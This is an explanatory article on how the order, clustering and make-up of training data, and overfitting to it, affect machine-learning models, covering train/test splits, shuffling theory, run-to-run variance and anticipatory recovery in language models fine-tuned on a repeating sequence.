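# How the order and make-up of training data, and overfitting to it, shape what a model does on new data

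## Training data, overfitting and what counts as new data

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets from examples. An image classifier learns from labeled pictures, and a language model learns by predicting each next piece of a text. What the model later does depends first of all on what the examples contain. It also depends on their order, what appears next to what within each example, and the share of the data that comes from each source. Finally, it depends on how tightly training fits the weights to the examples. A very tight fit can raise the model's score on familiar data but lower it on data that differ only a little, a problem called overfitting.

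### From examples to weights

The training set is the collection of examples that the training procedure uses. These examples come from the training distribution, a real or hypothetical source with its own proportions and regularities. For a collection of news articles, the source might be everything that forty English-language sites published between 2015 and 2020. Nobody can write down such a distribution in full, and the training set is only a finite sample of it.

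The loss is a number for how wrong the model is on an example. For a language model it is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. Training lowers the loss in small moves. A program takes a batch (a small group of examples from the training set), runs the model on it and averages the losses. It then calculates the gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew, and shifts each weight slightly the other way. This shift is a gradient step:

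new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The size of the step is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate. With a weight of 0.50, a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the step lowers the weight to 0.48. The program then repeats this with the next batch.

An epoch is one full pass over the training set. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a training set of 1,000 examples split into batches of 50, which makes an epoch 20 steps long. Real runs are longer, and *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, cites an image classifier that went through 1.28 million pictures 90 times in batches of 256, or 450,000 steps. Basing each of those steps on all the pictures at once would have taken 5,000 times as much computation, which is why people use batches. A batch gives only a noisy estimate of the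 gradient for the whole training set, though a larger batch gives a steadier one. Large language models often make only one pass because their training sets are so big.

Shuffling means putting the training examples in random order before splitting them into batches, usually anew for each epoch. If a file of animal pictures lists all the cats before the dogs, early training without shuffling would push the weights towards answering "cat" to everything, and later training on the dogs would have to undo this. After shuffling, each batch roughly resembles the whole set. Every example is still used exactly once per epoch, so the errors of the individual batches largely cancel out by the end of the epoch, provided the steps are small.

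The learning rate usually changes during training. With a constant rate, the weights keep jittering around the best values because each batch pulls them in a slightly different direction. For small steps, halving the learning rate halves the variance of that jitter, so learning-rate schedules lower the rate towards the end of training. Many schedules also begin with a warmup, a short period in which the rate climbs from near zero. The initial weights are random, and as Dive into Deep Learning's *Learning Rate Scheduling* points out, the first directions of movement may be close to meaningless. After the warmup, some schedules cut the rate abruptly at fixed points and others lower it smoothly. In both cases, the model takes smaller steps on examples it sees near the end of training than on those it sees in the middle.

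Most language models go through this procedure more than once. Pretraining is the first and longest training, on broad data such as web pages, books and computer code. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller, more specific data set, such as questions with good answers, or medical notes. Both stages work the same way, but they differ in the data, the number of steps and usually the learning rate. Fine-tuning changes the weights that pretraining produced, and the new loss does not penalize the model for losing abilities that the new data never require. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when training on other data makes a model lose what it learned earlier.

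### Two gaps

A model can score well on its training examples by memorising them, so a high score is weak evidence that it has learned anything general. Memorisation here means that the model can reproduce particular training examples or assigns them a raised likelihood. Large neural networks can fit even randomly assigned labels. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* explains that, for such models, low error on the training set doesn't guarantee either low or high error on other data. Developers usually check for generalisation with a held-out test set, which contains examples from the same source as the training data that were not used in training.

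A hypothetical model sorts news articles by subject. It gets 99% of its training articles right and 93% of the articles in a held-out test set. A second team later builds another test set, following the original procedure as closely as it can, and the model scores 85% on it.

The gap of 6 points between 99% and 93% is overfitting to the sample, which means doing better on the training examples than on held-out examples from the same source. The only systematic difference between the two groups of articles is that the weights were fitted to one and not the other. A gap like this doesn't by itself make a model bad. A model with 94% on the training articles and 91% on the held-out ones would have half the gap but would still be worse, because its held-out score is lower. In deep learning, the best predictors often do far better on their training data than on held-out data.

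The 8-point drop from 93% to 85% is harder to interpret. Part of it may be overfitting to the distribution, which means doing well on held-out examples from the same source as the training data but worse on closely similar data from another source. For example, the model may have learned that a certain byline layout goes with sports reports. That pattern would have held across the forty original sites, so it would have helped on the held-out articles just as it did on the training articles, but it would fail on sites that lay out their bylines differently. But the second team may also have happened to collect articles that any model would score lower on, perhaps because they were shorter or covered two subjects.

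Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, give a decomposition that helps here. Write L for the share of wrong answers, S for the original test set and D for the source behind it, and S′ and D′ for the rebuilt set and its source. Then:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The left side in the invented case is 7% minus 15%, or −8 points. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap. If developers try two hundred versions of a model and keep the one with the best test score, that score overstates how well the model performs, because they have in effect fitted their choice to the test set. Careful teams make such choices on a third portion of the data, the validation set, and use the test set only at the end. The last bracket comes from chance in which examples end up in the new set. With 10,000 test examples, its 95%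 confidence interval extends at most about 1 point either way. Recht and colleagues call this bracket the "generalization gap", a phrase that other writers use for the 6-point kind of gap.

The remaining bracket, the middle one, is the distribution gap, which includes the effects of both difficulty and overfitting to the distribution. Recht and colleagues note that with a single model there is no clear way to separate even the first bracket from the second, so they compare many models. Separating difficulty from the rest of the middle bracket requires an outside measure. Suppose human readers, who never trained on the forty sites, do 5 points worse on the rebuilt set than on the original. Difficulty would then plausibly account for about 5 of the model's 8 points, leaving 3 to explain. This assumes that what is hard for people is equally hard for the model, which may well be false.

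Papers use different terms for these problems. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) uses "training set overfitting" for gaps like the 6-point one, "test set overfitting" for adaptivity, and "distribution shift" for any remaining difference between the old data and the new. Here, distribution shift means a difference between the source of the training data and the source of the data the model is later used on. Overfitting to the distribution is instead a property of the model, so when two models face the same shift, one can lose far more performance than the other.

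The difference also matters for early stopping, a common safeguard that ends training once the loss on the validation set starts to rise. Developers normally take the validation set from the same source as the training set, so early stopping detects overfitting to the sample but not reliance on the byline layout, which still helps the model on every example from that source.

### When a random split misleads

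All this assumes that the held-out examples are new to the model. Developers usually pick them at random, setting aside a tenth or a fifth of the data they have collected. That works for many kinds of data, but it goes wrong when the examples come in clusters.

Suppose that each event in the news collection has ten near-identical articles about it, because ten sites rewrote the same agency report. The developers hold out a tenth of the articles at random. A held-out article covers an event absent from the training set only if the other nine articles about that event were also held out. The chance of that is roughly 0.1 to the ninth power, or one in a billion, so practically every test article covers an event that is also in the training set. Dive into Deep Learning compares a student who memorises the answers to past exams with one who learns the patterns behind them. If the exam reuses old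 questions, the memoriser does better. A random split of clustered data can reward memorisation in the same way. Exact copies are easy to filter out, but rewritten ones are much harder to detect.

The near-duplicates raise the held-out score above what the model would achieve on fresh events. This narrows the 6-point gap between the training and held-out scores without improving the model, and it widens the 8-point gap between the held-out score and the score on later news by the same amount. Some of what looks like overfitting to the distribution can therefore be memorisation that the split had hidden.

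How much a model benefits from such overlap depends on the task. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) studied datasets used to train models to flag unreliable news, and found that different outlets tend to carry similar stories within a few days of each other. They found no evidence that the models they studied exploited this, which makes sense because the labels belonged to whole sites, and knowing the event hardly helps to judge the outlet. The scores were distorted instead by having articles from the same site on both sides of the split, which let a model simply learn which site was which. Having read nine other versions of an article should help much more when the model's job is to predict the next word.

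Clusters also occur in data other than news. Google's teaching material on splitting data describes a project on texts by three authors, where a random split put work by each author into both the training and the test data. The model therefore learned from information it would not have in actual use. *The Perils of Point-Level Train/Test Splits* (2019), a blog post, describes a case where the leaked information was the name of an investor who appeared throughout one client's documents, in both the training and the test data.

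The remedy is to put each cluster entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Medical researchers test on patients who aren't in the training data, and financial analysts test on a different period. Where nobody has recorded the groups, *Beyond Random Split for Assessing Statistical Model Performance* (2022) suggests finding them with a clustering algorithm before splitting the data. A dataset can also have several kinds of cluster. *Yesterday's News* (2024), on detecting misinformation, sets out separate splits by time, event, topic and publisher. In the event split, every article with a keyword related to COVID-19 is held out for testing, and the rest are used for training.

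*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) goes further, arguing that random splits consistently overestimate how well language-processing systems do on new data. It recommends collecting more diverse data or, failing that, making the training and test portions as unlike each other as possible. But a split by date or by group introduces a distribution shift of its own, so the resulting gap combines several effects, much as the 8 points did. Google recommends a split by time for online systems (train on days 1 to 29, test on day 30) but warns that it works best with very large data sets, because in smaller ones the portions end up quite different from each other. The right split depends on the intended use. A hospital that wants to diagnose new patients should split by patient. The random split was right for the news model if it will only ever sort more articles about events covered in its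 training data.

### The assumption behind shuffling

Random splitting and shuffling both rest on the assumption that every example is drawn independently from the same unchanging source. Textbooks call this the IID assumption, for "independent and identically distributed". If it is true, every order of the examples is equally likely, so the order carries no information and shuffling loses nothing. Without the assumption, a score on held-out examples supports conclusions about other data only if one makes some further assumption about how the sources of the two are related.

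Shuffling cannot make the assumption true. It randomises positions, and ten articles about one event remain ten articles about one event wherever they land.

Real training departs from the assumption in at least three ways. First, it runs in stages. Fine-tuning data come after pretraining data, and the two are not shuffled together. Some developers also use a curriculum, a deliberate order of training data, for example from easy to hard. Because each gradient step starts from the weights left by earlier steps, the order of the stages can itself affect the final weights. Second, text comes in groups from particular sites and authors, each with their own habits of phrasing and favourite subjects, so one document makes the next from the same source easier to predict. Third, documents have dates. The world changed over the years covered by a news collection from 2015 to 2020, but shuffling treats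 its first and last articles as interchangeable, and users will give the finished model articles from after 2020.

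## How the order of examples changes the weights

The order of training examples can affect the final weights because the change each example makes depends on the current weights, which earlier examples have already changed. If each example changed the weights by a fixed amount, the total change would be the same in any order.

### Two steps in two orders

Suppose a model with weights w trains on batch A and then on batch B, with learning rate η. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two batches' losses at w. The step on A moves the weights to w − ηg_A. The step on B then uses B's gradient at this new point, which differs slightly from g_B.

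The size of that change depends on the second derivatives of B's loss, which make up a matrix H_B. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which B's gradient for weight i changes as weight j grows. Multiplying H_B by a small movement of the weights gives, approximately, the resulting change in B's gradient. Here the movement is −ηg_A, so B's gradient at the new point is about g_B − ηH_B g_A. Taking the step on B gives the first line below, and exchanging the letters gives the second:

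A then B: w − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

B then A: w − ηg_B − ηg_A + η²H_A g_B

Only the last terms differ, so:

(A then B) − (B then A) ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

H_B g_A measures how much a step on A changes B's gradient, and H_A g_B measures the reverse. When the two are equal, order makes no difference at this level of approximation. That happens if A and B are the same batch, or if their losses depend on entirely separate weights, which makes both terms zero. The effect of a single swap scales with η², so a learning rate ten times smaller makes the effect a hundred times smaller.

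As an example, suppose a model has one weight, w, which starts at 0, and η = 0.1. Batch A has the loss ½(w−1)², which is lowest at w = 1, and batch B has the loss ½(w+1)², which is lowest at w = −1. The gradients are w − 1 and w + 1, and both second derivatives are 1. If A comes first, its gradient is −1, so the step moves the weight to 0.1. B's gradient is then 1.1, so the second step moves the weight to −0.01. If B comes first, the weight moves to −0.1 and then to 0.01. In both orders, the weight ends slightly closer to the minimum of the batch that came last. The difference between the two results is −0.02, which matches the formula's 0.01 × (−1 − 1). The match is exact because the losses are quadratic.

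### Data sorted by label

The effect of order is much larger than a hundredth either way when all the A steps come first. After one hundred steps on A, the weight is at 0.99997. Each step on B then removes a tenth of the remaining distance to −1, and after one hundred of these the weight is at −0.9999, almost exactly where it would be if the model had never seen A. The average of the two losses is 1 at w = −1, compared with its minimum of 0.5 at w = 0. More epochs in this order don't help, because each one moves the weight back to about 1 and then to about −1. Alternating A and B keeps the weight between about −0.05 and +0.05.

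A model can fail to learn from data sorted by label, such as a file that lists all the cats before all the dogs. Daily Dose of Data Science's *Deep Learning Models Can Learn Non-Existing Patterns*, a newsletter article, describes two classifiers with the same initial weights, learning rate and other settings. One received its data in order of label and failed to converge, while the other received the same data shuffled and learned normally. The demonstration is informal and covers a single pair of networks, but the mechanism is clear enough. Order matters because each step uses only part of the data, and according to the article it would have made no difference if each step had used the whole data set.

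In the two-loss example, no single value of w suits both A and B, whereas a real network has enough weights to recognise both cats and dogs. But during a long run of cat pictures, no batch penalizes the network for always answering "cat".

### What shuffling cancels

The calculation for two steps extends to a whole epoch. If the steps are small enough, the weights after an epoch are approximately

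w − η × (sum of all g_i) + η² × (sum of H_j g_i over all pairs in which i comes before j)

where i and j now label batches. The first sum is the same for every order. The second has one term for each pair, and it is here that order enters.

One hundred A steps and one hundred B steps form 10,000 pairs of one A and one B. Each pair adds −η² to the final weight if A comes first and +η² if B does. The contributions from pairs of two As and pairs of two Bs cancel each other. In the sorted order, A comes first in all 10,000 pairs, so their contributions total −0.01 at η = 0.001. In a random order, the numbers of A-first and B-first pairs typically differ by about 800, so most of the contributions cancel and the weight ends less than 0.001 from 0. With strict alternation, the difference is only 100.

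The table gives the exact results for 200 steps from w = 0. For the two random procedures, it gives the standard deviation of the final weight around 0.

| Order of the steps | Final weight, η = 0.1 | Final weight, η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| All A, then all B | −1.00 | −0.0091 |
| A and B alternating | −0.053 | −0.00009 |
| One random shuffle | ±0.22 | ±0.0007 |
| 200 random draws with replacement | ±0.23 | ±0.013 |

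At the larger learning rate, shuffling prevents the severe failure caused by the sorted order but leaves a good deal of noise, because the last few steps have the most influence on the weights and shuffling does little to balance the examples across ten or twenty consecutive steps. The effects of order are also not guaranteed to cancel if someone chooses the order deliberately. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) found that a hostile order of clean, correctly labeled data can badly damage a classifier.

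### Fresh shuffles against sampling with replacement

The last row of the table describes the procedure that textbooks usually analyse. Each step picks an example at random from the full training set, whether or not it has already been used. After as many draws as there are examples, about 37% of the examples have not been picked, while others have been picked several times. Practitioners nearly always use random reshuffling instead, which puts the examples in a new random order for each epoch. For years, experience supported this choice but little theory did, because the weights partway through a shuffled epoch depend on which examples are still to come, and the standard proofs fail in that case.

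The early proofs covered strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point and at least a certain curvature everywhere. In *Why Random Reshuffling Beats Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Gürbüzbalaban, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2015) proved that if the learning rate shrinks from epoch to epoch and the weights are averaged over training, the excess loss (the distance above the lowest possible training loss) falls almost as fast as 1/k² after k epochs, compared with 1/k at best for sampling with replacement. In *Random Shuffling Beats SGD after Finite Epochs*, HaoChen and Sra (2018) assumed strong convexity and a further smoothness condition, and obtained a rate of 1/T² + n³/T³ after T steps on n examples, compared with 1/T for sampling with replacement. Ignoring constants, the shuffled rate becomes better after about √n epochs, or 100 epochs for 10,000 examples.

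It is less clear how much shuffling helps in practice. In *Random Shuffling Beats SGD Only After Many Epochs on Ill-Conditioned Problems*, Safran and Shamir (2021) considered the condition number, the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the loss. They proved that, for a fixed learning rate, shuffling brings no significant gain in the worst case until the number of epochs exceeds the condition number. Their worst cases resemble the two-loss example. Half the examples pull one weight one way and half pull it the other way, while a second weight has a much flatter loss. Progress in the flat direction requires a high learning rate, which makes the noise from the order of examples persist in the steep direction. Condition numbers in the thousands are not unusual, and with that many epochs, one could get closer to the optimum by using the whole data set for every step.

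Even so, shuffling need not cost anything. Until recently the proofs for ordinary convex losses (those without the minimum curvature) only worked for learning rates below roughly 1/n, far smaller than the ones people use. Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed this restriction for smooth convex losses. Up to constants, the expected excess loss after K epochs is at most

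D²/(ηnK) + min(1, ηnL) × ησ²

Here D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, L is the largest curvature, and σ² is the variance of the single-example gradients at the optimum. For sampling with replacement, the factor min(1, ηnL) in the bound is replaced by 1, so the shuffled bound is lower when η is below 1/(nL) and the same otherwise. In the two-loss example n is 200 and L is 1, which puts this threshold at 0.005, between the table's two values of η. The standard deviations are consistent with this, since shuffling hardly reduces the noise at 0.1 but cuts it about seventeenfold at 0.001.

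Liu's result is compatible with Safran and Shamir's, since shuffling can do no worse than sampling with replacement and still take very long to do better. Both results compare guarantees over a whole class of problems, so sampling with replacement could still do better on a particular one. They also concern the training loss for convex functions, and a neural network's loss is not convex. The proven gains build up over many epochs, so they offer little to a language model that goes through its data once. The stronger reason to shuffle its data is to avoid long runs of similar text.

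### Better orders than random

Alternation beats a random shuffle in the table, which suggests computing a good order instead of drawing one at random. *GraB* (Lu, Guo and De Sa, 2022) does this for problems where the right alternation is not obvious. Over an epoch, the differences between each example's gradient and the average gradient add up to zero in any order. But the running total can move far from zero along the way, and training converges faster the closer it stays to zero. In the two-loss example, the running total reaches 100 in the sorted order, typically a little over 10 after a shuffle, and 1 when A and B alternate.

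An earlier method stored all the gradients from an epoch and then built the next order greedily, always choosing the example that kept the running total smallest. This takes a lot of memory, and in bad cases the greedy order is worse than a random one. GraB (gradient balancing) places each example in the next epoch's order as it comes up. It subtracts the previous epoch's average gradient from the example's gradient and checks whether adding or subtracting the result would keep a running total smaller. If adding is better, the example goes in the next free place at the front of the order, and otherwise in the next free place at the back. Over later epochs, this spreads out examples that pull in similar directions, and it uses less than 1% of the greedy method's memory.

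For smooth losses, convex or not, Lu and colleagues proved that the leading term of GraB's error falls as T^(−2/3) after T steps, up to logarithmic factors. The known rate for random reshuffling with n examples is n^(1/3) × T^(−2/3), so with a thousand examples GraB's bound is about ten times smaller. The proof assumes that every example's gradient stays within a fixed distance of the average gradient. In the experiments, GraB generally lowered both training and validation loss faster than random reshuffling, using settings that the team had not tuned for GraB. The models were small, and the largest was a miniature version of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on two tasks.

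Lu and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on whether a data set has a best order. They took the order from the last epoch of a GraB run and used it, unchanged, to train a new model from scratch. This worked about as well as GraB itself for logistic regression, a convex problem, but not for a small image network. Their explanation is that the network's loss has many minima, and a good order depends on which one the weights are approaching.

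### How far apart two runs end up

The formula gives the difference in the weights right after two batches are swapped, but thousands of steps may follow. In the two-loss example, each later step at η = 0.1 shrinks any difference between two runs by a tenth, so a swap near the beginning has almost no effect on the final weights. In a neural network, later steps can instead enlarge the difference.

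Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, separated the effect of data order from other sources of randomness in training. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing. Jordan gave the initial weights, the data order and the data augmentation (random flips, shifts and blanked-out patches) separate random seeds, then varied one seed while holding the other two fixed. After one epoch, varying all three seeds produced a standard deviation of 1.33 percentage points in test accuracy, and varying any one alone produced 25 to 40% less variance. After 64 epochs, varying any one seed, including the one for data order, produced about as much variation as varying all three. The standard deviation over 4,000 runs was 0.158 points when only the initial weights varied, compared with 0.160 when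 all three did.

For long training runs, it makes little sense to ask what share of the variation comes from order. Jordan multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start of training and kept everything else the same, including the order. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks gave different predictions for 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch of data had a similar effect. Jordan reports that earlier studies had tried to measure each source's share and reached conflicting results. Two found that initialisation mattered more than order, and one found the reverse. Differences in training length may account for some of this.

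Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, examined when in training this sensitivity occurs. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, disturbed the weights of one copy, and trained both to the end on identical batches in identical order, so differences in order did not affect their results. However, one type of disturbance was a rescaled gradient step on a freshly drawn batch, which is close to what a change of order does to the weights. To compare the finished networks, they measured how far the loss rose along a straight line between the two sets of weights. A large rise, called a barrier, means that the two runs settled in separate valleys of the loss.

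At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a large barrier, and so was a disturbance of 0.01% of the network's initial scale. The same disturbance had much less effect 0.5% of the way into the run. By the halfway point, only disturbances of around 10% of the initial scale still separated the copies. A longer warmup, larger batches and a wider, shallower network all made training steadier, but no combination that Kwok and colleagues tried removed the sensitivity at the start. Networks that began from pretrained weights were generally much more stable.

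The earliest steps matter most when training a network, although the last steps mattered most in the two-loss example. A network's loss has many minima, and small early differences can decide which one the weights approach. In the two-loss example there is only one minimum, so early differences die out and the most recent batches determine where the weights end up around it. Jordan's control experiment fits this account. Repeatedly training a regularized linear model, whose loss has a single minimum, gave accuracies with a standard deviation below 0.01 points.

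Ending up in a different valley of the loss hardly changes a network's accuracy on new data from the same source as its training data. Across 60,000 runs of 64 epochs, with all seeds varying, Jordan's networks averaged 94.42% on the test set, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Most of that gap was due to chance in how the runs did on those particular 10,000 pictures. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Different runs make different mistakes, almost independently from picture to picture, and with 10,000 pictures this alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The observed standard deviation was 0.149 points. From the small excess, Jordan estimated that accuracy on the source of the pictures, rather than on this sample, has a standard deviation of 0.033 points between runs.

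The runs do differ in quality under distribution shift. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on the much larger ImageNet collection and estimated their true variation in the same way. It was 0.034 points on the standard validation pictures and 0.071 on the test set rebuilt by Recht and colleagues, but 0.257 on a set of sketches. Among fifty runs, the best and worst would on average differ by more than a point on the sketches. Fine-tuning can be far less stable, even without a deliberate shift. When Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, the estimated variation was 2.08 points, ten times that of the smaller version. All the random elements varied together in the ImageNet and BERT runs, so the results don't show how much effect order would have had alone.

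## What models pick up from an order that repeats

Shuffling the training data before each epoch gives every example new neighbours. If the order stays the same, each example always comes after the same other example, and over several epochs the weights can come to reflect that order, although no single example contains it. Most of the evidence comes from language models fine-tuned on a short, repeating sequence of news articles and from one experiment with modular addition, which showed a much stronger effect whose cause is still unclear.

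### Loss that falls before a document returns

Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, fine-tuned language models from Pythia, a family of pretrained models of different sizes, on news articles in a fixed cycle. In the main experiment, a model with about a billion weights trained on the openings of 100 articles. It took ten gradient steps on the first article, then ten on the second, and so on through all 100, and went through this cycle five times. The team chose the order at random and kept it the same in every cycle. Each input contained only one article, and the optimizer was plain gradient descent, which carries over nothing from earlier steps except the weights.

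The ten steps on article 1 sharply lowered the model's loss on that article. The loss then rose as the model trained on other articles, which is ordinary catastrophic forgetting. In the second epoch, however, the loss peaked at around article 60 and then fell, and by the time article 1 returned, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery. In a control run, they kept article 1 first but reshuffled the other 99 in every epoch, and the loss on article 1 kept rising until that article returned.

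They measure the effect with a recovery score:

recovery score = (peak loss − loss just before the return) / (peak loss − loss just after the previous training)

Each loss is an average over all the articles. If the loss is 0.5 just after training on an article, peaks at 2.5 and is down to 1.3 when the article returns, the score is (2.5 − 1.3) / (2.5 − 0.5), or 0.6. A score of 0 means no recovery, and 1 means full recovery before the model trains on the article again. The score can mislead for a model that starts from random weights, because such a model may predict text so poorly that training on any article lowers its loss on all the others. Yang and colleagues left those cases out.

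Larger models generally scored higher, with a sharp rise between 160 million and 410 million weights. Pretraining strengthens the effect but isn't necessary, since models of 410 million and 1 billion weights also showed it when trained from random weights. More gradient steps per article and shorter extracts also raised the score, while freezing the model's early layers lowered it. The common factor seems to be how closely the model fits each article before moving to the next. With a single step per article, which is closer to normal training, the recovery was slight and required a larger learning rate.

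The effect appeared with cycles of 10 to 200 articles. It weakened but did not disappear when Yang and colleagues hid up to 30% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) or shifted the extract by up to 128 tokens. Some image models also showed it. The team acknowledges that it compared training settings in only one set-up.

### What the fixed order improves

The team also compared fixed and reshuffled orders by online loss, the loss on each article just before the model trains on it. They used 100 articles and ten random seeds, and averaged the loss over epochs 2 to 5, since every article is new in epoch 1.

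| Weights in the model | Fixed cycle | Reshuffled | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.09 | 1.34 | 19% |
| 1 billion | 1.03 | 1.51 | 32% |
| 1.4 billion | 1.14 | 1.51 | 25% |
| 2.8 billion | 1.34 | 1.79 | 25% |

The fixed cycle did better at every model size. The average wait between two showings of an article is 100 articles in both cases, so a shorter wait can't explain the difference. The advantage is largest for the model with 1 billion weights, though one might expect from the recovery scores that it would grow steadily with size.

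These numbers measure how well the models remember articles they have already trained on. Yang and colleagues used the same articles for training and evaluation, and they say they were not studying generalisation to new documents. Online loss is also measured at a favourable moment for each article, just after the model has trained again on its neighbours in the cycle. It is the right measure for a system that keeps learning while it meets the same situations in a regular order, such as a robot with a daily routine. But most language models stop training before people use them and then receive requests in no fixed order, so the table gives little reason to train them on a cycle.

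### A learned sequence, or similar neighbours?

The model may have come to represent neighbouring articles in similar ways, so that training on one also lowers the loss on the other. Yang and colleagues lean towards this explanation over the one that the word "anticipatory" suggests, which is that the model has learned which article comes next. They built a very small model to show how similar representations could produce the effect.

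In that model, each article is a fixed list of numbers x_i. A matrix P, which changes slowly, maps the article to a point Px_i. A second set of weights, w, changes fast and has to match that point. In the simplest version, the loss on article i is

½‖Px_i − w‖²

After training on article 1, w sits at article 1's point. When article 2 comes up, the step on P moves article 2's point slightly towards w. Then w jumps to article 2's point, and the step for article 3 pulls article 3's point towards article 2's. Over many cycles, the points form a ring that follows the order of the articles. As w moves round the ring, it gets close to article 1's point before article 1 returns, so the loss on article 1 falls even though the model stores no rule about what comes next. With reshuffling, each point is pulled towards different neighbours in every epoch, so no ring forms.

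The small model reproduces the shape of the loss curves, but its recovery keeps growing over many epochs, whereas recovery in the language models peaked within two or three. It also doesn't explain why the effect is stronger in language models than in image classifiers.

To test the explanation on a real model, Yang and colleagues reversed short stretches of the sequence. Training on an article lowered the loss on the one before it nearly as much as on the one after it. They also took a model with 410 million weights after four epochs, trained copies of it on one article at a time, and measured the change in loss on each of the others. The effects were roughly symmetric. If training on article 7 lowered the loss on article 9, training on article 9 lowered the loss on article 7 by about as much. A model that had learned only that article 9 comes after article 7 shouldn't show this symmetry.

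This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. A small gradient step on article A lowers the loss on article B by about

η × (g_A · g_B)

where g_A · g_B is the dot product of the two gradients, which is large when they point in similar directions. The dot product is the same whichever article comes first. So when both tests start from the same weights, two articles will help each other about equally, whatever the model has learned about their order. Ten steps can go beyond this approximation, but rough symmetry is still what one should expect by default. Any knowledge of direction would have to show up in how the weights differ from one part of the cycle to another.

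The weights vary regularly over the cycle. When Yang and colleagues reduced the last layer of the model with 1 billion weights to its three main directions of variation, the weights followed a helix that made one full turn per epoch and gradually settled down. Training on one of two neighbouring articles also helped most with the other when the model was a few articles away from them in the cycle. The weights therefore reflect the current position in the cycle as well as which articles are neighbours. That is enough for anticipatory recovery, because the training schedule sets the direction by always presenting the next article. The models may have learned more about the sequence, but the results can be explained without it.

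### Classes that arrive in bursts

Models can anticipate what comes next in training even when particular documents don't come back. *Is your LLM a Sequence Model on the Training History?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, studies this in pretraining on a mixture of classes, rather than in fine-tuning. The model trains on one class for several steps, then on the next, in a predictable order. Transformers (the type of network behind most language models) anticipated the coming class, and more anticipation was associated with lower training loss. They achieved a substantial part of the advantage available to a model built explicitly to learn the class order.

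Developers usually record the training loss on each batch before updating the model on it, so this is the same measure as online loss. If batches come in a predictable order, anticipation can lower the recorded loss without improving the model on the same kinds of data in a different order. A shuffled validation set would reveal whether the model had improved in that sense.

The paper traces anticipation to a pressure during training that aligns the gradients of classes that are neighbours in time. One can see how such a pressure arises when training alternates between two batches, A and B. Averaged over both orders, the effect of the first step on the second changes the weights by

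½η²(H_B g_A + H_A g_B) = ½η² × gradient of (g_A · g_B)

The change has a plus sign, so it moves the weights towards values at which g_A · g_B is larger. By the approximation above, a step on A lowers the loss on B more at those values. With many classes in a fixed order, most of this increase is probably between neighbouring classes, because later steps weaken the effect of earlier ones. A fresh shuffle spreads the increase over all pairs.

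One experiment in the paper is harder to explain by similarity between neighbours alone, because the models anticipated the next class even though it could be predicted only from the previous two. How much this proves depends on the rule for the sequence. Suppose class A leads to B if X came before A, but to C if Y did. The weights after A still carry some trace of X or Y. If X and B have also become similar, because they are always two places apart, that trace is enough to favour B. But if neither of the previous two classes is informative on its own, adding up separate similarities would give no prediction, and the weights would need to reflect the combination. The paper concludes only that transformers "can partially behave like sequence models over the training stream itself".

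The order also changed how closely related the classes appeared when the researchers measured this in the trained model. When a model treats two subjects as similar, the order of training may therefore be part of the reason, along with a real resemblance.

### Modular addition in a fixed order

In the experiments so far, a repeated order affected the loss on material like that in the training stream. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) makes the much larger claim that a repeated order can determine whether a model generalises at all. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and nobody else appears to have replicated its results yet.

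The task is addition modulo 9,973, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 9,973. LeDoux trained a small transformer on 300,000 of the about 99 million possible pairs of numbers, or 0.3%, and tested it on a million others. Four runs used the same training pairs, initial weights and settings, but presented the pairs in different orders. Each run lasted up to 5,000 epochs, but stopped early if the model reached 99.5% accuracy on the test pairs.

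| Order of the training pairs | Test accuracy | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, then by its size | 99.5% | 487 |
| One random order, repeated in every epoch | 99.5% | 659 |
| A new random order in every epoch | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by the answer | 0.01% | 5,000 |

Guessing would give 0.01%. The model with reshuffled data learned its training pairs completely but hardly generalised. The model with data sorted by answer failed even on the training pairs, much as sorting data by label can stop a classifier from learning. The success of the repeated random order is the most surprising result, because nobody had designed that order to help. LeDoux reran both successful orders with six random seeds, and changing the seed also changed the training pairs. All six runs with the repeated random order generalised within 700 epochs, as did five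 of the six with the successful sorted order.

According to LeDoux, the effects of each step on the next point in similar directions when the order repeats, so they add up, whereas reshuffling makes them mostly cancel. Over 500 epochs, one equal push per epoch adds up to 500 times a single push if all the pushes are in the same direction, but typically to about 22 times if their directions are random. Adding up is not enough by itself, since the order sorted by answer also repeated in every epoch. LeDoux suggests that modular addition is a special case in which almost any fixed order happens to push towards a useful solution, and acknowledges that this may not hold for other tasks.

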